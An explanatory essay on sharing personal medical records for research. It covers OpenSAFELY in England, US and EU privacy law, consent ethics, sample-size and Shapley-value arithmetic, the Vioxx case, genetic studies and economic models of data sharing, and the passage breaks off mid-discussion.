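# Public benefit and private control: the case for and against sharing personal medical data

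## Medical records, their second uses and the question of consent

A patient record is the collection of diagnoses, prescriptions, test results, images and notes that clinicians make while caring for one person. When a doctor in England orders a blood test to check a woman's kidneys, the result enters her record and helps the doctor decide how to treat her. Later the same result may become one row in a study of millions of patients, perhaps to find out whether a common drug damages the kidneys. That study is a secondary use of her record, meaning any use other than her own care. Planning hospital services and training an AI model are also secondary uses. Researchers use the term "pooled data" for many people's records analysed together. Ethicists, economists and lawyers disagree about whether anyone has to ask her permission for secondary uses, and about what she owes to other patients.

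### The path of one blood test

How a patient's record is made available for a second use depends on the country and on who holds the data. One large route in England is OpenSAFELY, an analysis system that researchers at Oxford's Bennett Institute built on behalf of NHS England, which runs the national health service. According to the Bennett Institute's *What is OpenSAFELY?* (2020), the system then ran across the records of 24 million people and was expected to reach 55 million soon, or 95% of England's population.

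The result starts in the computer system of the woman's general practice, which uses software from one of two companies, TPP or Optum. The practice is the controller of her record, the legal term for whoever decides why and how to use personal data. An automated process copies the main tables of the record and replaces her NHS number with a code. The copy is now pseudonymised data, which someone can still link back to her. It is also de-identified data, a broader term for records without names or other direct identifiers, whether or not a code replaces them. People often call this copying extraction, though here the copy never leaves the supplier's data centre.

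The practice has less say than the word "controller" suggests. NHS England's guidance *OpenSAFELY COVID-19 and Data Analytics services*, last edited in May 2026, says that practices "give NHS England permission" to query the data remotely, but the model privacy notice on the same page tells patients that each practice "is required to let approved users run queries". The government has directed NHS England to run the service, so the permission is closer to compliance than to a free choice. A practice with legitimate concerns can still switch off access while it raises them, according to the leaflet *NHS OpenSAFELY* (2025).

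Nobody asks patients for consent before OpenSAFELY uses their records, but they can register an objection with their GP practice, known as a type 1 opt-out, and the service will then not use their records. The better-known national opt-out, which patients set through the NHS's *Choose if data from your health records is shared for research* (2023), does not normally apply to OpenSAFELY.

Next a researcher applies to study the drug. NHS England, or someone acting for it, decides on every project, and research also needs approval from a Health Research Authority ethics committee. For projects to plan or commission services, the health department and nominees of two doctors' organisations, the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners, must also agree.

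After approval, a program can join the woman's blood test to, for example, her hospital data without handling her name, because the process that coded her NHS number gives her the same code in other datasets. Once the data are linked, NHS England replaces the practice as controller of the linked data. *NHS OpenSAFELY Data Analytics Service pilot*, NHS England's privacy notice for the newer, non-COVID service, describes NHS England as joint controller with the Secretary of State for Health.

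In the system the Bennett Institute (2025) describes, researchers never see an individual patient's record. They write and test their code on randomly generated dummy data and publish the code, and the system then runs it on the real records. At least two trained people check the resulting tables and graphs before any are released. A secure research environment is a controlled computer system like this one, where researchers analyse records without taking copies away. The Institute chose this design because it does not think pseudonymisation is secure enough alone. Someone who knows a few facts about a patient can often work out which coded record is hers, which is called re-identification.

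If the woman lived in the United States, the laboratory that ran her test could remove her identifiers from the row and sell it. The Century Foundation, a US think tank, described this trade in a report from around the end of 2016. Data companies paid pharmacies, insurers and laboratories to install the same de-identification software. The software replaced each patient's name with a key that was the same at every source, so a buyer could combine a patient's records into a file covering years. One such company, QuintilesIMS, held files on more than half a billion people worldwide. The laboratory decides whether to sell the row and the buyer decides how to use it, including for AI training, and US health privacy law does not require either of them to ask her.

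### Why one patient's choice affects others

If the study that includes the woman's row finds that the drug harms kidneys, the people who gain are mostly strangers to her. Economists call a benefit of someone's action a positive externality when it falls on others and the person has no private reason to count it, and they call a cost that falls on others in the same way a negative externality. Sharing records can also impose such costs, since a note about an inherited disease reveals something about a brother or a daughter who did not consent.

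The finding is nonrival, meaning that any number of doctors can use it without using it up. It is also hard to keep people from learning it, and something with both properties is a public good. A patient who withholds her record can still benefit from the warning about the drug, which economists call free riding. The pooled data behind the finding are also nonrival, but whoever holds them can keep everyone else from using them, and much of the argument about companies depends on that difference.

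### How consent became the default

The rule that researchers should ask for patients' consent draws on two older traditions. One is medical confidentiality, which Porsdam Mann, Savulescu and Sahakian (2016), in *Facilitating the ethical use of health data for the benefit of society*, trace to the ancient Greek Hippocratic Oath, in which doctors promise to keep secret what they see and hear. This promise has a practical purpose, because patients who fear disclosure avoid care, pay privately to hide a procedure or give their doctors false information. Roughly one in six patients report doing something like this.

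The other tradition is research ethics. Informed consent means that a person agrees freely after being adequately informed about the use, its risks and its benefits. Prussian government directives contained an early version of this requirement by 1891. It took its modern form in the Nuremberg Code of 1947, which came out of the trial of Nazi doctors, and in the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki of 1964. The experiments that led to these codes harmed and sometimes killed people who had either refused or not understood.

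A study of stored blood results does nothing to anyone's body, and the results already exist. For these reasons, many jurisdictions that require consent in principle also allow a consent waiver, which is permission from an ethics committee or another authority to use records without asking the patients. Ballantyne and Schaefer's *Consent and the Ethical Duty to Participate in Health Data Research* gives the usual grounds for a waiver: asking would be impossible or impractical, or the study needs the entire dataset and would lose its validity if some patients dropped out. Porsdam Mann and colleagues reported in 2016 that institutions rarely used waivers because of worries about liability and a general culture of caution.

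Porsdam Mann and colleagues argue that the reason for requiring consent in dangerous experiments does not apply to research on existing records. They are right about the Nuremberg Code, which protects people from what experimenters might do to them and so gives weak support for requiring permission to read a kidney test. But the duty of confidentiality guards against disclosure, which is a risk when researchers use records. Whether waiving consent is defensible therefore depends a good deal on how well the system prevents records from being traced to patients.

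Several consent policies lie between asking every patient about every study and asking nobody. Under opt-in, researchers may use a record only if the patient agrees, while under opt-out they may use it unless the patient objects. Under broad consent, the patient agrees to a whole area of research, such as kidney disease, before anyone knows which studies will follow. Dynamic consent means asking the patient again as each new project takes shape.

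### Where US law starts

The main US health privacy law is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). Its Privacy Rule binds most healthcare providers, health plans, the clearinghouses that process claims, and their contractors. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) counts a laboratory report as protected information because it carries the patient's name or other identifying details. The Privacy Rule places no restriction on the use of data that the holder has de-identified by either of two methods. Under the "Safe Harbor" method, the holder removes eighteen kinds of identifier, from names and telephone numbers to full-face photographs, and must have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the patient. The date of a blood test is reduced to the year, and the patient's postcode to its first three digits, or to 000 if no more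 than 20,000 people live in the area those digits cover. Under the "Expert Determination" method, a qualified person judges that the risk of identification is very small and documents why. HHS accepts that some risk remains. The holder, such as a hospital, may even keep a code for tracing a legally de-identified record back to the patient, provided that it does not derive the code from information about the patient or disclose the means of tracing.

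HHS revised the Privacy Rule in November 2026. According to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, the revision takes effect on 19 January 2027, and its purposes are patients' access to their own records and the coordination of care. De-identification is not among those purposes. Pennic (2026), in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*, lists a 15-day deadline for giving patients their records, half the old one, and free transfers to health apps of the patient's choosing. The transfers matter for secondary use because HIPAA applies to institutions rather than to the data itself, as the Petrie-Flom Center's *A New Bill Would Extend Health Privacy Law to Your Phone* explains. A record that a patient sends to an ordinary consumer app therefore loses the law's protection.

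A Senate bill, S. 3097, would extend privacy duties to such apps and forbid anyone who receives health data without names from restoring the names. A Senate committee approved it 22 to 0 on 30 July 2026, but it is not law. The Senate HELP Committee's *S. 3097, Health Information Privacy Reform Act* also lists national standards for de-identifying the data the bill covers and a study of paying patients who share identifiable data for research. New protections can be short-lived, though. In June 2025 a federal judge in Texas struck down nationwide a 2024 rule that had given extra protection to reproductive health information.

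### Where European law starts

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts health data in a special category, which nobody may process unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), adopted in April as a draft for consultation, explain how those exceptions apply to research. EU or national law can authorise research on health data if it also sets specific safeguards. Where no such law exists, researchers can ask patients for explicit consent, which may be broad or dynamic. The GDPR presumes that research is compatible with the purpose for which a clinic first collected the data. A researcher therefore need not prove a link between treating a patient's kidneys and studying a drug, but still needs a lawful ground for the study. Researchers should use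 anonymised data where possible and pseudonymised data otherwise.

Under European law, a coded record is still personal data for anyone able to trace it back to the patient, whereas de-identification takes a record out of HIPAA. Much is left to national law, so a patient's position varies from country to country. Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and NHS England cites the provision on health and social care purposes as one of its legal grounds for OpenSAFELY. A separate EU regulation, the European Health Data Space, is adding a common way to access records for secondary use.

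The research route is open to companies as well as universities if their work is genuinely scientific, and the EDPB proposes six indicators for judging this. The test may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, that would define "scientific research" in the GDPR for the first time (Wyber, *What Counts as Scientific Research?*, 2026). The wording would matter a great deal to a firm training a diagnostic model on hospital records. Member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that they want to keep the existing definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation. Negotiations had not yet begun when Science Europe published its *Position Statement Digital Omnibus*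 on 27 November, so the law was still unchanged.

### Three positions

American and European law give the woman different protections, but neither settles what she ought to do or what others may ask of her. Porsdam Mann and colleagues argue that patients have a duty to share their records. They derive it from the duty of easy rescue, which is the duty to help someone greatly when the burden on the helper is small, and conclude that studies of records should not need consent where the risk to patients is minimal. If re-identification is easier than they suppose, the risk is no longer minimal, the duty of easy rescue does not apply, and their argument does not support waiving consent.

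Defenders of individual control hold that patients should decide whether to release their records, however useful those records might be to others. The Century Foundation takes this side, urging lawmakers to let patients, not companies, determine what happens to their information. It is criticizing a commercial trade that few patients know about. Someone could also object to that trade but still accept a university analyzing the same data in a secure research environment.

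The remaining position is sharing on collectively agreed terms, and Ballantyne and Schaefer come closest to it. They accept a duty to share and think that ethics committees could enforce it, but only for research that serves the public good. At a minimum, they would prohibit patents on the results and restrictions on publishing them. Committees would also consider whether the research helps neglected groups and whether researchers have involved patients. On this view, the woman's signed consent matters less than the conditions the public sets for using her data. The sale of her test result to a data company would probably not meet those conditions, but current US privacy law does not require it to.

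## Why pooled records are worth more than single ones

All three positions assume that researchers can learn things from millions of records that no single record shows. This is mostly right, but how much one more record adds depends on what the researchers are looking for and how many records they already have. Some records are very valuable on their own.

### A side effect that doubles

Suppose that a serious kidney injury affects 1 in 10,000 people who do not take a certain drug and 2 in 10,000 people who do. If a woman who takes the drug suffers this injury, her record cannot show whether the drug caused it, because some people suffer the same injury without taking the drug. Researchers have to compare people who take the drug with people who don't. With 1,000 people in each group, they should expect 0.2 injuries among the takers and 0.1 among the non-takers, and about three in four such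 studies would contain no injuries.

To work out how many people they need, researchers first fix two error rates. At the usual 5% level, they accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if the drug is harmless. They also usually want an 80% chance of detecting the harm if it is real, which statisticians call 80% power. The number n in each group is then approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

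where p₁ and p₂ are the two risks, 0.0001 and 0.0002, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the bell curve that correspond to the 5% level and 80% power. The squared sum is about 7.85, the square bracket about 0.0003 and the divisor 0.00000001, so n comes to about 235,000. Smaller harms need far more people, because the formula divides by the square of the difference in risk. If the drug raised the risk by half instead of doubling it, n would be about 785,000.

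The last column of this table gives the increase in the chance of detection when one more person joins each group.

| People in each group | Expected injuries, non-takers and takers | Chance of detecting the harm | Added by one more person in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 and 0.2 | under 1 in 10 million | 0.0004 in a million |
| 10,000 | 1 and 2 | 0.7% | 2.3 in a million |
| 100,000 | 10 and 20 | 45% | 3.6 in a million |
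| 235,000 | 23.5 and 47 | 80% | 1.7 in a million |
| 500,000 | 50 and 100 | 98% | 0.2 in a million |
| 1,000,000 | 100 and 200 | over 99.9% | 0.0008 in a million |

The formula is unreliable when researchers expect only a handful of injuries, so the first two rows come from an exact test. One more record adds almost nothing to the chance of finding the harm in a tiny study, where researchers will miss it either way, or in a huge one, where they would find it anyway. An extra record helps most in studies between these sizes, but even there it raises the chance by only a few in a million.

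Even with that number so small, a single record has some value because many people may take the drug. If 80 million people took it, the doubled risk would injure 8,000 of them. At 235,000 people per group, one more pair of records raises the chance of detecting the risk by 1.7 in a million. Multiplying that by 8,000 injuries gives an expected gain of about one injury detected for every 75 pairs. That is a best case, since doctors would have to act on the finding before the injuries happened. Whether anyone can owe a contribution of that size is a moral question that this calculation can't settle.

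### Vioxx

Large record databases can reveal a drug's harms, as they did with the painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx from 1999 to 2004. David Graham, a safety official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), led a study of 1.39 million patients of Kaiser Permanente, an American health insurer and hospital group. According to KFF Health News' *FDA Silenced Expert on Safety Warnings for Vioxx, Sen. Grassley Says*, 26,748 of them took Vioxx and 40,405 took its competitor Celebrex. The whole study contained 8,143 cases of serious coronary heart disease. *Review of the cardiovascular safety of COXIBs compared to NSAIDS* reports that the odds of serious coronary heart disease were 1.59 times as high on Vioxx as on Celebrex, and 3.58 times as high at doses above 25 mg a day.

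The records were better at showing the harm than at measuring it. In his *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*, Graham told the Senate that his study implied nearly 28,000 excess heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths. He thought this was far too low, and estimated 88,000 to 139,000 using the risks from Merck's two trials.

Those trials also came first. According to the timeline in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, the FDA received the VIGOR trial results in June 2000. In that trial, 0.5% of patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. By the formula above, detecting a difference that large takes only about 2,900 people in each group, not a million records. But the early explanation was that naproxen protects the heart, and Vioxx stayed on sale until September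 2004, when a second trial, APPROVe, found the same harm against a placebo. The Kaiser records did help with that dispute, because they showed no sign that naproxen was protective. The odds of heart disease were 1.14 times as high in people taking naproxen as in people who had stopped taking such painkillers some time before.

Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, used British GP records to study how soon researchers could have detected the danger of Vioxx (rofecoxib). They matched 3,218 Vioxx users who had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure with 10,745 users who had not, and compared current users with people who had stopped. With one year of data, the result was compatible with anything from a 94% reduction in risk to a fourfold increase. With two years, the estimate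 was a 48% increase, but the margin of error still included no effect. With three years, the estimate was almost the same, at 46%, but the margin had narrowed to between 18% and 81%, which made chance an unlikely explanation for the increase.

A second method, which compares each patient's prescriptions just before the event with the same patient's earlier prescriptions, gave a clear signal after two years. Moslemzadeh and colleagues conclude that records could have revealed the harm within two years of launch, which is optimistic. By their own account, the method exaggerates risk while use of a drug is rising, as it normally is after a launch. They also knew in advance which drug and which harm to look for. Two years after launch, the FDA had already had the VIGOR results for eleven months. But the records could still have settled the argument about VIGOR sooner, and Vioxx stayed on sale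 for more than three more years.

With still more records, researchers can compare drugs with one another. *Risk of acute myocardial infarction during use of individual NSAIDs* pooled six databases covering 8.5 million new users of anti-inflammatory painkillers and 79,553 heart attacks, enough to estimate a separate risk for each of 28 drugs.

### Findings that appear only in large samples

A genome-wide association study compares the DNA of people with and without a condition at a million or more points. With that many comparisons, the 5% significance level would produce tens of thousands of false alarms, so geneticists use a level of 5 in 100 million. In the kidney example, that change alone would raise the number of people needed in each group from 235,000 to about 1.2 million.

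The Psychiatric GWAS Consortium's *A mega-analysis of genome-wide association studies for major depressive disorder* (2013) tested 9,240 people with depression and 9,519 without, the largest such sample at the time, and found no genetic variant that reached significance. By 2018, geneticists had data on 135,458 cases and had found 44 regions of the genome significantly associated with depression. *Trans-ancestry genome-wide study of depression identifies 697 associations implicating cell types* (2025) included 688,808 cases, and just over half of its effective sample came from electronic health records.

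Larger samples also revealed more genetic regions linked to other psychiatric conditions. *Recent genetic findings in schizophrenia and their therapeutic relevance* reports that researchers found 22 regions for schizophrenia with about 21,000 cases and over 100 with almost 37,000. For bipolar disorder, *Genetic contributions to bipolar disorder* reports very few findings until samples passed 10,000 people, and 64 regions once there were more than 40,000 cases.

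Zhu, Simons and colleagues (2026), in *Genetic architectures of brain-related traits are shaped by strong selective constraints*, explain why the findings arrive in quick succession. A variant can be detected when the share of variation it explains exceeds a threshold. That threshold is inversely proportional to the sample size, so doubling the sample halves it. The genetic risk of depression is spread thinly over variants at a very large number of sites. Nearly all of these variants fell below the threshold in the early studies, and a great many crossed it at about the same time as samples grew. The DNA from the 9,240 people in the 2013 analysis was therefore worth collecting, although it must not have looked that way at the time.

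Even hundreds of findings do not make a useful test for one person. A risk score built from the 2025 results explains at most 5.8% of the variation in people's liability to depression. Given one person with depression and one without, the score ranks the person with depression higher about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The findings are more useful for drug research because they cluster around the targets of existing antidepressants.

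### Learning curves

Researchers who train a model to recognise images or predict disease can plot its error against the amount of training data. This learning curve often follows a power law, in which the error is proportional to M^(−β), where M is the number of examples and β measures how fast the error falls. *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2019) estimates β from published image-recognition results. Its five estimates range from 0.033 to 0.143, with a mean of 0.082.

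At the mean exponent, doubling the data cuts the error by about 5.5%, since 2^(−0.082) is 0.945. The paper gives 5.9%, which is probably a mix-up, because that is how much the error would rise if the data were halved. Halving the error would take about 4,700 times as much data.

The image-recognition results date from 2015 and 2017. None of them involved patient records, so 0.082 is an illustration, not a forecast for medical models. Jones and Tonetti also cite estimates of 0.07 to 0.35 for speech, translation and images, which would mean a fall of 5% to 22% per doubling.

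On a curve like this, each added example helps less than the one before, and there is no threshold to cross. With β at 0.082, one more example cuts the error by about one part in 120,000 when the model has 10,000 examples, and by one part in 12 million when it has a million. A hospital with a few thousand scans therefore gains far more from a partner's data than a national archive would. By contrast, in a gene search that is still below its threshold, one more record can be worth more as the pool grows.

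### Dividing the value among the records

*Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) begins with the question "How much is my data worth?" One simple way to answer it is to remove one person's record and measure how much worse the result becomes, but *Data Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) rejects that measure as inequitable.

Suppose Anna and Ben took a drug and Carla did not. A comparison needs at least one person who took the drug and one who did not. (A real one would need thousands of people, but the arithmetic is the same.) If a set of records is worth 60 points when it allows a comparison and 0 when it doesn't, each record alone is worth 0. The removal measure values a record by how many points are lost when it is withdrawn. If Anna withdraws, Ben's and Carla's records still allow a comparison, so Anna's record is worth 0, and so is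 Ben's for the same reason. Carla's is worth all 60 points, even though it would be useless without at least one of the other two.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, avoids this by imagining that the records arrive one at a time, in every possible order. Each record gets the average of what it adds on arrival:

φᵢ = average over all orders of [V(Pᵢ with i) − V(Pᵢ)]

Here Pᵢ is the set of records that arrived before record i, and V is the value of a set.

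| Order of arrival | Anna adds | Ben adds | Carla adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, Ben, Carla | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Anna, Carla, Ben | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Ben, Anna, Carla | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Ben, Carla, Anna | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Carla, Anna, Ben | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Carla, Ben, Anna | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Average | 10 | 10 | 40 |

The shares add up to 60. Anna and Ben get equal shares because their records are interchangeable, and Carla gets four times as much as either of them because hers is the only record of its kind. In the kidney study, an 80% chance of detection divided among 470,000 people averages 1.7 in a million per person, about twice what the last record to arrive adds.

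*The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) describes how researchers value real training data by letting V stand for a model's performance on test data. The number of possible sets doubles with each extra record, so exact calculation soon becomes impractical, and Jia and colleagues offer approximations. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) reports that the method is becoming a standard way to judge data quality, particularly in healthcare. But the values depend on which test data the researchers choose, a problem that *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts* (2026) examines. They also depend on who else is in the pool, so a second non-taker would cut Carla's share. A patient's record therefore has a definite value only for a particular study and alongside a particular set of other records.

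### Where the rule breaks down

A single record can matter a great deal when a condition is rare. If a condition affects one person in ten million, a case among 1,000 people taking a new drug would arise by chance in only about one such study in 10,000, so doctors would be right to take that record seriously. For a disease with four known patients, a fifth patient's record increases the world's evidence by a quarter.

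Records from people whom earlier research left out are also worth more than the average. In the 2025 depression study, people of non-European ancestry supplied 23% of the effective sample, and including them accounted for 100 of the 293 newly found regions. *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* (Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues, 2022) shows a similar pattern. As *Estimating the Number of Polygenic Diseases Among Six Mutually Exclusive Entities* summarises it, data from 5.4 million people yielded 12,111 variants, which account for nearly all the heritability that common variants can explain among Europeans. One more European record would therefore add almost nothing to the map, which is only 10 to 20% complete for other ancestries.

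Extra data can also add little because they are the wrong kind. Jones and Tonetti cite a study of Amazon's sales forecasts, which improved with more weeks of data on a product but hardly improved with more products. Medical prediction may well behave similarly, improving with longer patient histories but not with more patients. Other economists they cite think the returns to data are bounded, since forecasting error cannot fall below zero.

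Medical data also contains errors. In the Institute of Medicine's *Healthcare Data* (2010), William Crown, who ran a health data company, describes insurance claims in which men appear to have had hysterectomies and patients are counted twice because they changed insurer. A study can compensate for random errors like these by including more people. If a fifth of the people listed as taking the kidney drug never took it, the study would need about 343,000 people per group instead of 235,000.

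Adding more records does not correct an error that always runs in the same direction. Suppose the drug is harmless, but doctors tend to give it to sicker patients, who would suffer 1.2 injuries per 10,000 even without it. With 235,000 people per group, researchers would probably notice nothing, but with 4.3 million per group they would have an 80% chance of wrongly finding that the drug causes harm. In the British Vioxx study, researchers had to adjust for patients' history of cardiovascular disease, which was present in 43% of those who had a heart attack, stroke or heart failure and 29% of the others.

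It is less clear whether careful records can make up for small numbers. *A continuum of genetic liability for minor and major depression* reports that a study of 5,282 Chinese women, all with severe and recurrent depression, found two variants, while a study of 9,240 more varied European cases had found none. The European data did not confirm either variant, but this is weak evidence against them because both are uncommon in Europeans. However, *Genetics of Major Depressive Disorder in a Homogeneous Population with Uniform Phenotyping* reports that a study of 16,655 uniformly assessed cases found only one region. So far, larger samples have worked better for depression than more careful records, partly because diagnoses taken from health records share most of their genetic signal with diagnoses from clinical interviews.

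So far, this section has covered only what a record is worth to research. The same blood test may also determine which drugs are safe for the woman whose kidneys it describes. An insurer could use it to refuse her cover, a possibility that Jones and Tonetti say they leave out of their economic model. A blackmailer needs only one record, if it includes a name and a diagnosis that the patient wants to hide. The 1.7 chances in a million that her record adds to a study therefore don't measure what she could lose if it leaked. Removing her name makes the record much less useful to a blackmailer but only slightly less useful to a researcher, as long as nobody can work out whose it is.

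## The economic argument: benefits and harms that fall on other people

Sharing a patient's medical record can benefit other people much more than it harms her, yet she may have no selfish reason to share it. This can leave a country worse off, as an invented example shows.

Suppose there are a million patients, and each shared record produces health benefits worth £50 in total, spread evenly among them. Each patient then gains £0.00005 from any one record. Sharing her own record costs a patient £10, counting both her worry and the small chance of a leak. She therefore loses more than she gains by sharing, however many others share, so if patients think only of themselves, nobody shares and nobody benefits. If everyone shared, each patient would gain £50 and lose £10, leaving her £40 better off.

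A fixed £50 per record is unrealistic, since an extra record is worth more to some studies than to others, but this matters little because the patient's own share of the benefit is tiny either way. The assumption that patients are selfish matters more, because people give blood to strangers for free, and some would share a record too. The example explains why patients might share too little, but it does not show that they would share nothing.

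### Payment, compulsion, defaults and safety

Now suppose that sharing still costs 900,000 of the patients £10 each, but costs the other 100,000 £200 each because their records contain something they badly want to hide. The best outcome is for the 900,000 to share and the 100,000 to keep their records private, because £200 is more than the £50 that each record would add.

| Policy | Records shared | Total gain | Each ordinary patient | Each patient with a sensitive record |
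|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each patient decides alone | 0 | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| £10 payment, funded by a tax on all patients | 900,000 | £36 million | +£36 | +£36 |
| Compulsion | 1,000,000 | £21 million | +£40 | −£150 |
| Opt-out, where objecting takes £20 worth of trouble | 900,000 | £34 million | +£35 | +£25 |
| Compulsion, after privacy costs fall by 90% | 1,000,000 | £47.1 million | +£49 | +£30 |

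A £10 payment is just enough to persuade the ordinary patients, and those with sensitive records turn it down, so the government does not have to know whose records are sensitive. The table leaves out the cost of running a payment scheme for 900,000 people. A poor patient may also accept £10 for a record that a richer one with the same diagnosis would keep private.

Compulsory sharing also produces an overall gain, but it costs the patients with most to hide £150 each, which the total does not show.

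Under the opt-out, a selfish patient would object, because objecting saves her £10 and loses her almost none of the benefit. Ordinary patients stay in only because objecting is more trouble than it is worth to them. All 900,000 would leave if it took one click, but nobody would if it took £300 worth of trouble, and sharing would then in effect be compulsory. A government that wants both an easy opt-out and a high rate of sharing is therefore relying on patients' goodwill, or on their not getting round to objecting.

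Making records safer does not by itself persuade a selfish patient to share, because even a £1 cost far exceeds the two-hundredth of a penny the patient gains by sharing. But it makes the other policies cheaper and fairer. Once a secure research environment has cut the £200 cost to £20, even compulsion leaves every patient better off, provided the environment costs less to run than it saves.

### A drug company that has to buy its data

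A drug company, rather than taxpayers, might fund the payments by buying the records in the hope of profiting from what it learns. *Data-Driven Health Innovation and Privacy Regulation* (Conti, D’Annunzio and Reverberi, 2024) examines whether such a company would buy enough of them.

In their model, the company sells a standard treatment to everyone and could develop a better one for patients with certain genes. Patients do not know in advance whether they have those genes. The company first decides whether to invest and what to pay for a record, offering everyone the same amount. Each patient then accepts or refuses. If the research succeeds, the company bargains over the new drug's price with the government, which pays for all treatment. The chance of success equals the share of patients whose records the company holds, so with 15% of the records it has a 15% chance.

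A patient who refuses is just as likely to receive the new drug as one who accepts. Her own record makes almost no difference to whether the research succeeds, so she shares only if her privacy cost β is no higher than the payment δ:

β ≤ δ

The drug's value does not appear in this condition, however many lives the drug might save, so this is a pure case of free riding.

To see how far the company falls short, let A be the average health gain per patient if the drug succeeds, and s the fraction of that gain that the company captures through the price. Privacy costs range evenly from zero to B. To obtain a share d of the records, the company must offer a payment of dB, and it pays this to a share d of the patients, so the data cost it Bd² per patient in the population. But most of the patients who accept would have taken less. Their actual privacy costs add up to only half as much, Bd²/2.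 Leaving aside the fixed cost of research, the company chooses d to maximise the first of these expressions, while society would do best to maximise the second:

Company: sAd − Bd², which is highest at d = sA/2B

Society: Ad − Bd²/2, which is highest at d = A/B

The company therefore collects at most half as many records as would be best. It collects even fewer if the government is good at bargaining, because that lowers s.

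With invented values of £60 for A, £100 for B and one half for s, the best share is 60% of the records, but the company buys only 15%, at £15 each. It will also invest only if the fixed cost of research is below £2.25 per patient, although the project is worthwhile at any cost up to £18.

Halving everyone's privacy costs would double the share of records the company buys, to 30%. Conti and colleagues therefore conclude that privacy protection can increase drug research. This is a good reason to doubt that privacy and research must conflict, but it applies only to protections that make sharing less risky. A rule that makes records harder to use could reduce that research.

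One might expect the problem to shrink if patients who shared were more likely to get the drug. This could happen because the company already has their genetic profiles and has to find other eligible patients with an imperfect test. Let ε be a non-sharer's chance of getting the drug as a fraction of a sharer's, and φ the chance that the research succeeds. A patient now shares if

β ≤ δ + φA(1 − ε)

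When ε is one half, the company can pay less, about £9.50 a record. But it buys slightly fewer records, 14% instead of 15%, because the drug reaches fewer of the patients who withheld their records and so earns less. The best share rises to 75%, because each extra record now also gives its owner a better chance of treatment.

If the company can tell how much each patient minds sharing her data, perhaps by guessing from her health and income, it can pay her only as much as she needs to agree. In the same example, it would then collect 79% of the records, which is slightly too much sharing instead of too little. Some patients share for nothing in the hope of getting the drug, so the company pays less for its data than patients lose in privacy.

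### When the records are free

A public agency could avoid the bargaining by giving the company every patient's record for free. In the simplest version of the model, where everyone has the same chance of getting the drug, the company would use them all because more data can only improve its chance of success. The drug would then be certain to work and would be worth £60 per patient. Privacy costs would average £50 per patient, leaving £10 to cover the cost of research.

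With free access, the company ignores the £50 and goes ahead if research costs less than £30, its half of the £60. If research costs £5 per patient, society gains £5 per patient from a drug that the company would not have attempted if it had to buy the data. If research costs £20, the company still goes ahead, and society loses £10 per patient.

Free access is much safer when privacy costs are low. If secure handling reduced the average privacy cost to £10, the project would be worthwhile at any research cost up to £50, but the company would pursue it only up to £30. The company might then turn down some good projects, but it would never pursue a bad one. Advocates of free access for companies therefore need to show that the records are secure, even if the medical benefit is large.

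The agency could also charge for access. With the average privacy cost back at £50, a fee of £20 per patient would make the company go ahead only if research cost less than £10 per patient, which is also when using every record is worthwhile. It would be better still to release only the 60% of records whose owners mind least. The company's expected revenue and society's gain before research costs would then both be £18 per patient, so the company would invest exactly when the research was worthwhile. This match depends on the company capturing half the benefit. But nobody can look up how much a patient minds. An opt-out might separate out the patients who mind most, though only if objecting takes the right amount of effort.

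### Who should have the right to sell

A model with one company leaves out a major attraction of data, which is that many firms can use the same data at once. Jones and Tonetti put this property, called nonrivalry, at the centre of their economic model. They imagine hospitals that each train skin-cancer software on images from their own patients. Software trained on images from every hospital would be better, but a hospital may gain too little from selling its images, or may fear that a competitor will use them to replace it, which economists call creative destruction. A patient has less reason to care which firm survives, and would happily sell the same scan to several of them. This is the central argument of Jones and Tonetti's *Consumers should own their data*.

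In the model, each sale a firm makes creates data, and data makes every firm that uses it more productive. People can consume more when firms use one another's data, but they dislike having their data shared. Jones and Tonetti compare the best possible arrangement with three others: consumers own the data, firms own it, or the law forbids firms to sell it. The table shows results from the numerical example in their 2019 working paper and from a 2018 draft that used somewhat different assumptions.

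| Arrangement | Share used by other firms, 2019 | Welfare compared with the best, 2019 | Share, 2018 draft | Welfare, 2018 draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 56% | 100% | 66% | 100% |
| Consumers own the data | 49% | 99.5% | 59% | 98.9% |
| Firms own the data | 13% | 92.5% | 16% | 89.2% |
| Ban on sales | 0% | 39.6% | 0% | 34.3% |

A welfare figure of 92.5% means people are as well off as they would be under the best arrangement if they had 7.5% less to consume. When firms own the data, they sell little of it but use all of what they have on their own customers, which is more than the customers would like.

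The best share is the square root of [η/(1 − η)]/κ, where η measures how much data adds to output and κ how much people mind other firms having their data. With η at 0.06 and κ at 0.20, the share is 0.56. If consumers own the data, it falls to 0.49, because firms with some monopoly power pay less for data than it is worth to society, which lowers the number under the root by a quarter.

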